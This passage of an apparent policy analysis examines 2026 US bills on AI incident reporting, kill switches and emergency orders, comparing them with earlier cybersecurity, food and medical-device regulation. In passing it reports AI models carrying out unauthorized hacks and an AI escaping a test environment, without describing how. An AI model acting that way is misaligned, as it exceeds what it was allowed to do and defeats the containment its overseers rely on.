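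The sponsors did not connect H.R. 9477 to the Kill Switch Act. Developers would report to the Commerce Department under H.R. 9477 and to Homeland Security under the Kill Switch Act. The bills also cover different models and list different incidents, so a developer might have to report one event twice. If Congress wants a reporting system to support a shutdown power, it should use one set of definitions and send the reports to one department.

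The last row of the table weakens one argument for the substitute view. Moran offered developers strong legal protection in June but co-sponsored a bill without it in July. At least for this sponsor, the limits in a reporting bill did not carry over to a stronger one. If H.R. 9477 had already been law, though, its limits would still have applied to reports companies filed under it.

Advocacy groups do not seem to treat the bills as alternatives, since the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI endorsed both. Mark Beall, the network's president, argued in a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that developers able to monitor and shut down their agents would release products faster and win more customers.

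### What the timing can show

Incident reports cannot have led to the Kill Switch Act, because H.R. 9477 was not law and Commerce had received no reports under it. The sponsors also cannot have drafted the text in response to OpenAI's disclosure, which came after the text was stamped on July 13. But the disclosure helped them attract attention. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) and other coverage connected the bill to the attack. Lieu cited unauthorized hacks by AI models as a reason to pass the bill before the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

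The FRONTIER Act similarly gained its emergency orders between the June discussion draft and the July bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes that seven-week interval as fast for Congress. Representative Erin Houchin, another sponsor, pointed to that week's escape from a test environment in a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the office's summary of the bill already describes the emergency orders, and its file name is dated July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the escape. The sponsors had almost certainly written that section before they heard the news.

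The June export controls on Anthropic's models are a more likely influence on the FRONTIER Act. The act's emergency orders come with hearings and court review. This looks like an attempt to replace an improvised power with a regular one, although the sponsors have not confirmed this.

In both cases, members of Congress moved from planning to emergency powers within weeks. The planning bills evidently did not satisfy them, which counts against the substitute view. But introducing a bill is easy, and the substitute view is mainly about what Congress does after it passes one. Congress had passed neither kind of bill by early December 2026.

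The two bills could also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could not use another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to the act's emergency section. The Kill Switch Act does not mention that section. If both passed as written, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security order was really based on imminent catastrophic risk and therefore unenforceable. The department would answer that it was responding to an incident that had already happened.

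### Proposals from autumn 2026

By September the debate had shifted toward letting officials order changes to a model. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, and Lieu repeated the call for a kill switch after a researcher resigned from Anthropic. The September letter from advocacy groups also asked for mandatory, independent testing both before companies used a model internally and before they released it.

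Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said in March that Congress needed a federal standard, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). In October she announced a framework on catastrophic risks. Her approach gives the government a larger part in testing than the FRONTIER Act does. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she argued that the national laboratories and other federal experts must take the lead in testing frontier models. Government testers would be well placed to judge whether a developer had fixed a problem, which would matter a good deal if officials could order the developer to fix it.

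Two House plans came out on November 19. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a broad safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer had co-sponsored a more modest bill, H.R. 9333, which included a voluntary flaw database, five months earlier and still went on to seek broader legislation. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. It is hard to judge how far any new powers would reach until the sponsors publish bill text.

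The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a gap that a power to order corrections could fill. An emergency order would have to describe any change the developer could make to remove the danger, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met its conditions. But for lesser dangers, nobody could order a developer to make the repairs its auditor recommended.

Congress could fill that gap with one more clause, allowing the under secretary to require a repair when the auditor found the developer's own plan inadequate. The auditor's report would supply most of the evidence. This is the bills' best example of planning work that could directly support a stronger power. The clause would still leave the decision to officials, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends. The group accepts that approved private assessors could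 eventually take over much of the checking, but argues that the government must always keep the authority to act.

### Three earlier cases

Congress has faced similar choices in other fields.

| Field | Reporting | Power to give emergency orders to companies | Main events before Congress acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Voluntary sharing law in 2015, mandatory reporting law in 2022 | Proposed in 2010, never enacted as a general power | Large data breaches, then attacks on software suppliers and a fuel pipeline |
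| Food | Registry required in 2007, opened in 2009 | Mandatory recalls in 2011 | Outbreaks of food poisoning |
| Medical devices | Federal rules in 1984 | Mandatory recalls in 1990 | Deaths from faulty heart valves, and evidence of missing reports |

The details of food, device and cybersecurity regulation complicate the question of whether planning laws lead to shutdown powers or replace them. At first glance, reporting requirements look like groundwork in food and devices, where a recall power followed within a few years, and more like a substitute in cybersecurity.

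### Cybersecurity

In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins introduced a bill that would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency. The Department of Homeland Security could then have ordered the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to take protective measures. The orders would have expired after 30 days unless officials renewed them. Critics called the bill an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that a much older communications law already gave the president broader powers and their bill would make those powers more precise.

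A Senate committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off the country's internet during mass protests, which made the nickname far more damaging. The senators tried again with a version that expressly denied the president any power to shut down the internet. By 2012 they had replaced the emergency powers with security standards for critical infrastructure. They later made those standards voluntary, but opponents still blocked the bill twice that year.

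Congress passed the voluntary Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, after hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office. The Act did not displace the emergency powers, which had disappeared from the main Senate bill more than three years earlier because of public fear of government control. The same legislative package let Homeland Security issue emergency directives to civilian federal agencies, where private companies had no grounds to object.

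Voluntary sharing then proved insufficient. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye revealed that hackers had broken into its network, which led to the discovery that they had also compromised SolarWinds software used across the government. Senator Warner, who later wrote S. 5061, pointed out that no law had required FireEye to disclose the breach. A ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, and Congress made reporting mandatory in March 2022, soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears of further attacks.

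These crises led Congress to move from voluntary to mandatory reporting, but no further. The 2022 law also generally bars governments from using a company's report to regulate it, much as H.R. 9477 would. In 2021, officials used an older transportation security law to issue orders to pipeline companies without waiting for Congress. The Commerce Department did something similar with export controls in June 2026. If older laws keep proving barely adequate in emergencies, Congress has less reason to write a better one.

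The 2010 bill's history also suggests that Lieu and Moran took a political risk by putting "kill switch" in the title of H.R. 9917, since opponents of the earlier bill had used the phrase as an insult. The phrase is still a problem abroad, where customers worry that Washington could cut off American AI. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, relays a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back against talk of an American technology kill switch.

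Political objections to CISA could also make it harder to give the agency shutdown powers. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that such objections had helped hold up a long-term renewal of the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law. Members who hesitate to let CISA receive voluntary tips may not want it to order companies to turn off their main products.

### Food

In 2007, after contaminated ingredients from China poisoned pets across the United States, Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to create a registry of dangerous food. Companies would have 24 hours to report any food that was reasonably likely to cause serious illness or death. The FDA could not order most food recalls at the time. It could ask a company to recall a product, warn the public, or go to court to seize the product.

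Peanut products contaminated with salmonella sickened more than 700 people in 2008 and 2009, and nine died. The House passed a bill with mandatory recalls in July 2009, before the FDA opened the registry that September, so registry reports cannot have persuaded the House. Another salmonella outbreak led to the recall of about half a billion eggs in 2010. The Senate passed its version that November, and President Obama signed the law in January 2011.

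The outbreaks drove this change. Members of Congress had also been proposing a recall power since the 1990s, long before the registry existed. But the registry had become useful by the time the law passed. In early 2010 a food company reported salmonella in a flavoring ingredient it had bought, and the FDA traced the ingredient to well over a hundred products. Companies recalled those products before officials had linked any illness to them. Without the registry, an official with a recall power would have found out much later.

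Under the 2011 law, the FDA must first give the company a chance to recall its product voluntarily. The agency did not issue its first mandatory recall order until 2018, partly because companies usually recalled products themselves once it threatened to use the power. Officials might likewise use a shutdown power over AI mostly to press companies to comply with their requests.

### Medical devices

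The FDA's 1984 rules required device makers to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The malfunction requirement is close to the near-miss rule in H.R. 9477. A 1976 law already allowed the agency to ban a device or order the manufacturer to repair it, replace it or refund its price.

In 1986 the congressional investigative agency now called the Government Accountability Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. The reporting rules applied to manufacturers and importers, and hospitals often told neither them nor the FDA. Doctors were also learning around then that one model of the Björk-Shiley artificial heart valve could break inside patients. The manufacturer withdrew it in 1986, but tens of thousands of people already had one, and hundreds eventually died after theirs broke. A House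 committee published a critical investigation of the valve in early 1990.

Congress responded that year by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, and by letting the FDA order recalls. In this case, the crisis and the reporting system both contributed to the new powers. The number of missing reports mattered more than the contents of those filed, and investigators could measure that number only because a reporting rule existed.

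An AI reporting law could be useful in the same way if someone outside the agency checked it. The FRONTIER Act would partly provide for this by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the private auditors were independent and numerous enough. The under secretary would also send Congress anonymized incident data each year from 2028. Neither report would estimate how many incidents companies had failed to disclose, and such an estimate was the most important finding about medical devices.

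### How much the cases can show

In all three fields, crises did more than accumulated reports to make Congress act. The evidence that reporting laws lay the groundwork for stronger ones is that reporting made food officials more effective and exposed a serious weakness in device safety. None of the cases clearly shows a reporting law preventing a stronger one, but that effect would be hard to see because it would consist of bills that nobody introduced.

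Three cases cannot establish a general rule, and other fields followed different paths. Drug companies have had to report serious side effects since the 1960s, but decades later the FDA still had no general power to order drug recalls. Congress let regulators order car recalls long before 2000, when it required manufacturers to submit detailed early-warning data after a series of fatal tire failures. For cosmetics, it enacted mandatory reporting and a recall power together in 2022. This variety fits the view that planning laws and shutdown powers develop independently better than it fits the view that planning laws lead to shutdown powers or the view that they replace them.

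The FDA already had inspectors, laboratories and decades of legal authority when Congress gave it power to order recalls of food and medical devices, but no federal agency has a comparable role in AI. Members of Congress might therefore see an AI shutdown power as a much bigger step than those recall powers, or they might grant one sooner because officials have few other tools.

Congress took a little over three years to go from the food registry law to mandatory recalls, and the same step took six years for medical devices. At that pace, a reporting law enacted in 2027 would lead to a shutdown power between about 2030 and 2033, while developers release new frontier models every few months. Anyone who expects a serious AI emergency before then has good reason to want reporting rules and a shutdown power in the same bill, just as Congress combined reporting and mandatory recalls for cosmetics.
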